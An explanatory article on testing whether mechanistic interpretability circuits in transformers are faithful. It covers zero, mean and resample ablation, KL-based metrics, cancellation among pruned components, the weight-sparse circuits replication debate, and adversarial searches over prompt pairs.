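# Adversarial ablation, patching and masking as tests of whether an interpretability explanation is faithful

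## Mechanism claims and the ablations that test them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. A typical result is a claim that a few of the network's thousands of parts are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by ablation: they remove the other parts, or replace their outputs with something uninformative, and check whether the behaviour remains. In an adversarial test, an optimizer or a search procedure picks the removals, replacements or inputs that count most against the claim.

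### A circuit for completing a sentence

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLPs, which consist of units called neurons, transform the information at a single position. The network then converts the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probability of each next token.

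A component is any part of a model that a method can remove separately, such as a head, a neuron, a piece of a weight matrix, or an edge (the connection that carries one component's output into another's input). A circuit is a subset of components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. It examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56.

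The circuit has 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use that signal to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the correct answer less likely, and eight "backup" name movers that take over the copying when the regular ones are knocked out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as a test case because the right answer is a single token and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions.

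### The standard test

The claim under test is that the 26 heads are sufficient to reproduce the model's output when everything else is removed. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) sets out the usual procedure for a circuit made of edges.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt of the same form, in which a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John". Save every component's activation, that is, the numbers it outputs.
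3. Run the clean prompt again. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source computes on this run. Every other edge carries the saved activation from the corrupted run.
4. Compare the output with the one from step 1.

In step 3, the input to a component $v$ is

$$\sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the activation of component $u$ on the present run, $z'_u$ is its saved corrupted activation, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. With every $i$ at 1 this is an ordinary clean run, and with every $i$ at 0 it is equivalent to the corrupted one. Nothing in the formula forces $i$ to be a whole number. Many methods let it take any value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept), and such a number is a mask.

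Hanna and colleagues normalised each circuit's performance as $(m - b')/(b - b')$ to put tasks on one scale. Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on corrupted ones. They looked for circuits that use 1–2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and recover at least 85% of performance. Wang and colleagues removed whole heads instead of edges and reported the share of the logit difference that remained. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and their circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87%.

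### What to put in place of a removed component

Replacing an activation with the one from another input, as in step 3, is called patching, or resample ablation when the aim is to remove information. The two main alternatives are zero ablation and mean ablation, and each of the three methods rests on a different assumption.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which assumes that zero means "no contribution". This can be wrong because a later component may rely on the average value of an earlier one as a constant offset. Removing that offset disturbs the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and stopped using it.

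Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so it assumes that the set varies in exactly the respects that matter. Wang's team averaged over prompts that have the same grammar as the IOI sentences but use three unrelated names, so no name is repeated. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept the information that some name is a duplicate, which is half of the solution. Mean ablation also assumes that the model processes an average activation normally, although it may never produce one.

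Resample ablation avoids that last problem, since the replacement is a value the component does take on some input. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, argues for this method. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the present input, and the direct test of that is to insert the output from a different input. They rarely mean that the output is literally unused, since overwriting it with enormous numbers would break the model. The drawback of resampling is that the replacement brings in information about the other input, so the result depends on which input it was.

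These choices change the result of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the IOI circuit and got systematically lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation. When they removed edges instead of heads at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation places this edge in the circuit because the model needs positions, but resample ablation leaves it out because the replacement carries the same positions. The example supports Miller and colleagues' conclusion that a set of prompts alone does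 not determine a correct circuit.

### Measuring the difference between two outputs

The logit difference looks at two tokens only. A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the ablated model's, then

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the full model and the circuit give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the full model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1. On one prompt the circuit gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. On another prompt the full model gives the same probabilities but the circuit gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the divergence is 0.144. So KL divergence counts overconfidence as an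 error too. The circuit recovers 18% of the full model's logit difference on the first prompt and 209% on the second. The average is about 114%, which looks like a decent match even though the circuit was badly off both times. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel out when averaged.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers prefer plain task accuracy to KL divergence, because KL divergence also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens that are irrelevant to the task.

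### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of a component that is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, component C produces the answer if either A or B supplies a signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient. Removing A alone from a clean run changes nothing, because B is still there, so A is not necessary. If C instead needs both A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

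Either-or arrangements occur in trained models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. A circuit without the backups can therefore pass the standard test. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary search methods tend to produce such incomplete circuits. Selecting for a good match and a small circuit favors keeping one branch and dropping the other.

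Completeness is the property that the circuit contains every component that contributes, backups included. Wang and colleagues define it by further knockouts. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$\left|\, F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \,\right|$$

should be small. In words, circuit and model should still agree after losing the same components. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, removing the regular heads from both will expose it. The difficulty lies in "every". A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a test that samples a few of them may miss the revealing one. Chen and colleagues use a cheaper criterion, which is to remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. That needs a single removal, but it cannot show whether circuit and model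 respond alike to smaller ones.

### Matching outputs and matching computations

Papers on circuits usually call the score from the standard test "faithfulness", but it measures only whether outputs agree. Mechanistic faithfulness is stronger and requires the explanation to match the computation the model performs. The IOI work illustrates the difference. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's was 0.46 away. Judged by outputs alone, the naive circuit is the better explanation. But when they knocked out random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, from both the naive circuit and the model, the model kept far more of its performance. The naive circuit produced the right output but lacked part of the mechanism, so accepting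 it would be a false acceptance, in which an unfaithful explanation passes the test.

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it also tests claims about what each component computes. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph of simple steps and matches each step to a component. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3. Then A's activation on an input that begins with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one that begins with 8. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component in the hypothesis, it substitutes the activation from a random input on which the hypothesised step has the same value. At components that are unimportant under the hypothesis, it substitutes the activation from any random input. It makes all these swaps in the same run and measures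 how much performance remains. On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial versions of a hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the full version, which permits more swaps, recovered 72%. A common account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, recovered 35%, rising to 86% after the researchers let information flow along further paths.

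### How researchers score circuits now

Current practice stays close to the standard test. Its reference point is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built to compare methods for finding circuits. It covers indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The pairing is fixed because a different counterfactual would in effect change the task.

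The score for one circuit is the normalised logit difference, which is 0 for a model with everything ablated and 1 for a match with the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line at 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), and 0 is best. Only CMD measures sufficiency in the sense used here, because CPR rewards circuits that score higher than the full model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of an open competition on the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and the best entries had a CMD of 0.02. The highest CPR on the same task was 2.43, whereas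 a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1.

A CMD of 0.02 is close to perfect, but it describes agreement under one replacement per prompt, chosen in advance. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so that recovered edges can be checked against the true ones. Exact patching of one edge at a time, which had reached a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28 on this model, below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing. The contrast is only suggestive, because the models differ and Mueller and colleagues ran the slow exact method on fewer examples. They also note that a method that scores each edge separately may predict poorly what happens when many edges are removed at once, a weakness that more examples would not fix.

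### The worst permitted intervention

Let $L(r)$ be the divergence between the model's output and the circuit's under intervention $r$. The standard test measures $L$ for one $r per prompt$, and causal scrubbing averages $L$ over randomly drawn $r$. An adversarial test searches for the maximum of $L(r)$ over all the interventions that the claim permits, which can be much larger than the average. If one intervention in a thousand gives a divergence of 5 and the others give 0, the average is 0.005, and random sampling will probably make the claim look correct.

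Redwood Research concedes in its write-up that causal scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way, and suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes the result most. More recently, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on how masks are chosen. It splits a language model's weights into small pieces and predicts which of them matter for each input. The original model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.71. The loss is 2.84 with random masks on the pieces judged unimportant, and 2.99 with the predicted importances themselves as masks. When an optimizer chooses the masks, typically by projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps that stay within the permitted range), the decomposition holds up moderately well against about 20 steps but not at all against 160.

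An adversary free to insert enormous numbers could break any circuit, whether or not the explanation is faithful. If the permitted range of values is too wide, the test will falsely reject a faithful explanation.

Within the permitted range, an adversary can choose the input, the replacement activations and which components to remove. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varies widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and they advise researchers to report the worst case along with the average. If a component is judged irrelevant, its activation should be replaceable by its value on any permitted input, including the one least favorable to the explanation. The standard test removes everything outside the circuit at once, but removing only some of those components may reveal errors that cancel when all are removed.

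## How removed parts can cancel each other

A wrong explanation can pass the standard test if the components outside the circuit have large effects in opposite directions, because removing them all together leaves the output unchanged. Adversarial tests are mainly meant to expose this cancellation.

### Two components that offset each other

Suppose a model's output is the sum of three components that contribute +2, +5 and −5, so the output is 2. A researcher claims that the +2 component is sufficient and discards the other two. Zero-ablating both leaves the output at 2, so the claim gets a perfect score. But each discarded component affects the output more than the one the researcher kept. Removing only the +5 component gives −3 and removing only the −5 component gives 7, while removing only the +2 component gives 0.

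Random masks reveal part of the problem. If each discarded component gets its own mask, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the output is

$$2 + 5(a - b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two masks. The average output is still 2. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the standard deviation of the output is 5 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 2.0. A researcher who looks only at the average output sees nothing wrong, while one who records the error on each draw does. Even then, only 4% of draws move the output by more than 4, and the worst case is 5.

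The gap widens when many small components share the cancelling contributions. If a hundred components of +0.05 each replace the +5, and a hundred of −0.05 each replace the −5, the standard deviation under random masks drops to about 0.2, but removing just the positive components still moves the output by 5. An optimizer that searches over masks can find that removal, but random sampling almost never will.

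Other common checks also miss the pair. Removing the kept component changes the model's output from 2 to 0, so the component looks necessary. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues removes the same members of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, then compares their outputs. With the kept component removed, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 5 − 5 = 0, so they agree. The test never removes anything outside the circuit from the model, so it never separates the +5 from the −5.

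Mean ablation helps only if the two contributions are constant. It then replaces each with its own value, so nothing changes, whichever of them the researcher removes. If the contributions vary between inputs, mean ablation removes each one's deviation from its average, and these deviations can cancel just as the raw values did.

### Whether cancellation counts against an explanation

One could argue that a pair of nodes with no net effect is irrelevant. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván discuss a toy model in which node A performs the task alone while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. They consider A alone a perfectly good circuit. They criticize the usual minimality test, which removes one node at a time and therefore rates the +1 and −1 nodes as indispensable. If the researcher merges those two nodes into one, the merged node can be removed, so the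 result depends on how finely the researcher has divided the model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adopts the stricter rule that two components both count as important on an input if they can be removed together but not separately. It does so because researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. Suppose the −5 component is essential on some other input. An explanation covering both inputs has to keep it, along with the component that contributes 2. On the original input those two sum to −3, so the combined explanation fails there, even though each explanation worked on its own input.

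The same paper describes an extreme case. For every training input, someone invents a component that produces the model's output on that input by itself. They then add one last component, equal to the model's weights minus all the invented ones, so that the components sum exactly to the original weights. The result is a lookup table of the training data, and building it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It passes a test that keeps only the matching component for each input, because the removed components cancel as a group. A test that left some of them in place would expose it.

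### Why pruning favors cancelling removals

Pruning methods search through many sets of removals for the smallest circuit that scores well. The score is the same whether the removed components do nothing or cancel each other out, so the search can select a set that cancels almost perfectly. This would be a coincidence if a researcher chose the components without looking at the score.

Such coincidences are easy to find because there are so many possible removals. Suppose each of 40 components adds a whole number between −10 and 10 to the output. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose which ones to remove, but at most 401 possible totals for the chosen set, so each total comes from more than 2.7 billion choices on average. Real networks are not simple sums, and a circuit has to work on many prompts at once, which rules out most of these coincidences. But real graphs have thousands of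 components, and the prompts for a narrow task are similar.

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* at Goodfire, wrote in a comment on Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) that zeroing or averaging lots of nodes in a very big causal graph can give "basically any end result you want with very few nodes". This is because the search can remove nodes that matter to the computation but whose effects cancel in exactly the way the right answer requires. Bushnaq's team had seen similar things when pruning graphs of their own decompositions, and Bushnaq suspected the same problem in recent work on neurons but had not verified it. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary decide which of the discarded nodes to remove and which to leave in.

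In announcing their paper, Bushnaq's team went further, saying their experience casts "some doubt" on the subnetworks that most other methods find. Those methods typically use random ablation or resampling without an adversary, or look for the largest set of nodes they can remove without changing the output. The team is generalizing from its own graphs to other people's, so the claim needs checking case by case. One reason to take it seriously, which Drori mentions, is that earlier researchers got good performance on vision tasks by masking networks with random weights, which had learned no mechanism for a mask to uncover.

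### Cancellation across inputs

Errors can also cancel between inputs. A wrong hypothesis may make the model do better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average loss looks right. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small artificial examples to show that Redwood Research's method can pass false hypotheses for this reason.

In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers. The last number is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing the last number with the one from a random input:

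- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1. This lowers the output by 2, which happens to correct the model's mistake, so the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1. This raises the output by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 resamples. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though every change to the last number changes the output. Random labels gave an average error of 6, so the model did much better than chance.

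This cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes. If its error were 0 on every input, no replacement could reduce it, so there would be no gains to offset the losses. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task and recommend checking the loss on individual inputs.

Another remedy, suggested in the discussion under their post, was to judge a hypothesis by the worst set of swaps it allows. A co-author of the post agreed that this would catch their main examples, but expected the maximum to be less smooth and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. A further suggestion was to compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's instead of the correct answers. In the example above, the outputs differ by 2 in half the cases, so the false hypothesis would fail. The objection was that an explanation would then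 have to reproduce the model's random noise, which may have nothing to do with why the model performs well. Another commenter replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may help or hurt a great deal on another.

Comparing outputs input by input solves the problem in the addition example, but it doesn't detect the +5 and −5 components, because the output on that input is still exactly right when both are removed. A test can detect them only by removing one without the other.

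### The circuits of weight-sparse transformers

In 2026, researchers disputed whether pruning produces misleading circuits in practice. The dispute concerned *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which an OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which should make the computation easier to trace.

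They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a single neuron or one channel through which a layer reads or writes. For each task, they gave every node a mask of 0 or 1 and trained the masks to reduce both the number of nodes kept and the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The masks are the same for all prompts and token positions. A removed node is fixed at its average activation over the general training data.

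Circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of similar ability, compared at a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the correct answer). The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. As a further check, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the network, and performance on the task collapsed.

They acknowledge that these circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Activations with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable for some tasks but not for others. Causal scrubbing also requires the circuits to keep working when irrelevant nodes take any value from the general training data. In early experiments, this requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

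Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation. They argue that an average activation the model never produces matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. Even then, unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. In one task, paired prompts share a variable name, so patching leaves the name unchanged and fails to detect the part of the circuit that copies it.

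The claim that unnatural activations usually do harm is plausible for removals chosen at random. But the pruning method trains its masks to find removals that do no harm, so it will select any exceptions. The check that removes the circuit does not rule out such exceptions either, because in the earlier example, removing the component that contributed 2 also destroyed the output.

Better evidence comes from testing predictions about the unpruned model. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If the full model works this way, a long nested list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and unmatched brackets in a code comment also caused mistakes, as predicted from the circuit. Cancellation among removed nodes cannot explain these results, because nobody removed any nodes. However,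 the results support only this one circuit. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they write that full confidence will need some variant of causal scrubbing.

### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori repeated the work with two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach". Another was a simplified version of indirect object identification, where the pronoun in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" has to match the first name. The third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop. The main result largely held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, though the advantage was weaker on the punctuation task.

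Drori then looked for signs that the circuits differed from the original computation.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of the "he"/"she" task, in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05 (above 95% accuracy), though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task. The larger size is mildly reassuring, but a method that isolates existing computations should have found no good circuit.

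In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit keeps this head but not the nodes that control its attention, so it attends equally to every token. The head's value nodes carry the information it copies. The circuit still works because it keeps only the value nodes that respond to names and hardly at all to other words.

Some nodes have roles in a circuit that they don't have in the original model. In one circuit, a node responds to the gender of the first name and raises or lowers the score of "him" accordingly, but in the original model its activation at the last token does not depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit distinguishes questions from statements, but in the original model its activation at the last token does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

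A pruned circuit can behave differently from the original model on prompts that weren't used for pruning. For the simplified indirect object task, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 89% of the time on these prompts and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

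Drori's experiments used different models and tasks from the original study, and a different kind of ablation. Gao's team used mean ablation, while Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with circuits of around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against pruning for size and task loss alone, but weaker evidence against the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori also says that the results have little bearing on weight-sparse training itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, have since found that 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse transformer have a single short description of their function. That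 result doesn't establish whether pruned circuits are faithful, because it concerns individual weights.

A commenter on Drori's post, apparently a member of Gao's team, called the demonstration that nodes and attention patterns behave differently after pruning "very crisp" and did not dispute the main conclusion. The commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. When the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, its abstract still said that the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

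### How much of this is cancellation

The nonsense task fits Bushnaq's argument well. A search that can find removals whose effects add up to zero can also find removals that add up to another desired change, such as a preference for "when" over "she". The missing attention pattern looks like two removals compensating for each other. Without the attention pattern, the head should pick up information from irrelevant words, but the value nodes that would carry it are also gone. Restoring only those value nodes would test this, but Drori does not report doing so.

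Drori did try a measure that bears more directly on cancellation. It ranks nodes by how much the loss rises when each is ablated alone, then counts how many of the top 20 or so are in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly. Cancellation would produce this result, because nodes could matter individually but not when removed with many others. Drori is wary of this reading because the nodes missing from the circuits were active nearly everywhere and seemed uninterpretable. They may only keep activations within their normal range, much as a constant offset would.

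The changed roles are harder to classify. Removing a node's inputs changes its activation, but the final answer may stay correct, either because other changes offset the error or because the pruned network does the task in a different way.

Drori also found a separate problem, in which rescaling makes a circuit look sufficient even though it has lost most of the evidence for the answer. Transformers rescale the residual stream before the final output, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Suppose the full model's vector has a size of 10, of which 5 points towards the correct answer. After rescaling, the signal is 0.5. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of the original signal, 0.5, in a vector of size 1 also ends up with 0.5. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the original model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. The circuits then generalised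 better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the factors only partly solves the problem. Bushnaq argues that adversarial ablation makes this step unnecessary, because an adversary can put discarded nodes back, which restores the size of the vector and shrinks the amplified signal.

Both pronoun rules give the same answer on every prompt that Drori used for pruning, so the task loss did not favor the model's own rule. This, rather than cancellation, explains why so many circuits followed the wrong rule. A stricter choice of masks on those prompts might not reveal the difference either, but a single prompt with two names of the same gender does.

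## Searching for inputs and replacement activations that break a circuit

Drori found the revealing same-gender prompts by guessing which rule the pruned circuits had learned. A search can find such prompts without a guess by running a fixed circuit on many inputs and selecting those where its output differs most from the full model's. With resample ablation, the search can also vary the prompt that supplies the replacement activations.

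### A million pairs of prompts

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) introduced this test in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* and ran it on three published circuits. Two of them, the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer transformer without MLPs and predicts which parameter of a Python function comes next in the function's written description.

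For each task they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, then paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. On each pair they ran the standard test for edges and computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. They reported the average, the high percentiles and the maximum over all pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
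|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

This search samples pairs at random. It doesn't use a gradient to move from a bad pair to a worse one, so the maximum is only the worst of the pairs sampled.

### How many samples a percentile needs

Random sampling can put an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence, but not on its true maximum. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. The sample's own 95th percentile would be too low about half the time, so the researcher uses the sample's 96th percentile as a safety margin. That number is too low only if at least 96% of the draws came from the lower 95% of the distribution, and the binomial formula gives the exact probability of this. With 1,282 independent draws, the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. In the notation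 of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, this is the case p = 0.95, δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. The guarantee holds for any shape of distribution and any size of model.

The million pairs are not independent, because each clean prompt appears in a thousand of them. The paper suggests treating them as 1,000 independent draws, which is cautious. On that basis, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 93% chance of being an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. The sample can still miss rarer failures. If a circuit fails on one clean prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt.

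A researcher could draw more samples where failures seem likely, but the average over those samples would be biased. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects this bias by reweighting the samples, and gives confidence intervals that remain valid when the researcher monitors the results and adapts the sampling in response. The method estimates the average of a bounded score, not its maximum. KL divergence is unbounded, so a researcher would have to cap it before using the method.

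### What the worst pairs have in common

In the worst IOI pair, the original prompt had Tiffany and Sean going to the house and Sean giving a basketball to someone. The corrupted prompt had Samuel and Adam going to the garden and Daniel giving a drink. The model's most likely next token was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst pairs involve a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when such an object appears. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" at the extreme percentiles, but also on some other objects and some combinations of object and place.

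The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this idea. They contain only six different clean prompts, of which three mention a basketball, two a necklace and one a kiss. All ten pairs also fit another pattern, in which a man gives something to a woman in the clean prompt and all the names in the corrupted prompt are men's. A breakdown by object and place cannot separate the two explanations. "Them" is also a natural way to finish the corrupted sentence, since Daniel could be giving the drink to Samuel and Adam. The replacement activations may therefore have carried over some of the answer to the corrupted prompt.

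The docstring failures look similar. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which was not a parameter in the clean prompt. The authors infer that components outside the circuit play a strong role and perhaps activate only on certain inputs. But those components might carry parameter names on every input, and "file" might just be a name the circuit picks up easily.

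For the greater-than circuit, the authors attribute the worst cases to the task. Every corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, after which almost any two-digit number is possible. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible endings. There are five after 1694 (95 to 99) and 98 after 1601, so a useless circuit that just gave the corrupted prompt's output would score ln(98/5) = 2.98 on this pair. If the clean year were 1650, which has 49 possible endings, it would score ln(98/49) = 0.69. The search therefore favors years late in the century, whatever the circuit contains, because they allow larger errors. The worst pairs did have clean years such as 1694 and 1788, but the circuit's top answer on them still matched the model's.

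The averages are another reason for caution. If the model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 0.6%. Three quarters of the IOI pairs scored above 4. By this measure the circuit fails on a typical pair, so the maximum is not a rare exception.

The published examples are also hard to reconcile with the scores. In the seventh-worst IOI pair, the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, and the circuit gives it a logit of 17.10 against 15.63 for the next token. Such outputs would normally have a divergence of 1 or 2, but the listed value is 13.50. The second-worst docstring pair has the same problem. The scores may cover more than the final prediction, or the listed outputs may come from a different run. Either way, these figures deserve less weight than those from a second experiment, where the scores and outputs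 are consistent.

### Matching the corrupted prompt to the clean one

Earlier researchers had tested these circuits with more closely matched pairs. In IOI, the clean and corrupted prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. In greater-than, they had the same event and century. In docstring, only the parameter names changed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free mixing by arguing that the published explanation of IOI does not depend on the place or the object, that the task does not require the extra information they remove, and that all the prompts still follow the same template.

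An appendix reports the same search with a million matched pairs, drawn independently. The mean divergence drops to 0.59 for IOI, 1.38 for docstring and 0.08 for greater-than, and the maxima drop to 8.83, 9.97 and 0.60. Most of the average divergence in the first experiment therefore came from the mixing.

Matched pairs give clearer evidence against the IOI circuit. The divergence is below 2.5 on 99% of them, but the worst is 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with fewer than 6 under free mixing. This search therefore found rare failures in a circuit that usually does well. In all ten listed pairs, the circuit confidently repeats the giver's name, as if Jacob had given the necklace to Jacob. The circuit's S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent this repetition.

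The greater-than result also becomes more informative, although the divergence is small. When the start year is 1520, the model's top endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. It seems that the full model is biased toward round numbers here and the circuit has lost that bias. This didn't show up in the mixed search because late years dominated its list of failures.

Eight of the ten matched IOI failures involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. However, the corrupted prompt now contains the same object, so the replacement activations still carry information about it. A component that responded only to the object would behave much as before. If the object matters, it probably matters in combination with the names.

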